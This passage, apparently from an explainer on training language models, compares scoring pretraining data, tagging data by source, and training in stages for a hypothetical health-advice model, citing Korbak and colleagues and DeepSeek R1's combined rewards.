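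Scoring the data took extra compute, although Korbak and colleagues judge the amount small compared with pretraining because the scorer can be much smaller than the model. Source markers would take almost no extra work if the developer has kept records of who wrote each answer. Their weakness is that some sources don't cover every topic. If only forum members discuss a certain rash, the model has to infer what a doctor would say about it and may repeat the forum's advice in a doctor's tone.

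### When separate stages are still better

Mixed training and source markers both work best when all the data exist in advance. Doctors' ratings and patients' outcomes can't be collected beforehand, because they depend on answers the model hasn't yet learned to write. Training in stages also lets a developer start from a model that another company has pretrained, test it after each stage, and repeat only the stage that went wrong. When a scarce signal should override a plentiful one, training on it last achieves this without anyone having to choose how heavily to weight each signal.

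Developers can train in stages and still use several signals within a stage. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek added up rewards for correct reasoning, general helpfulness and consistent language. The health model could learn from tagged forum replies and doctors' answers together, then from doctors' ratings of its own advice. If the developer adds a later stage that trains on patients' recoveries, it could still use the doctors' answers for some updates while it waits for results, so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from them.
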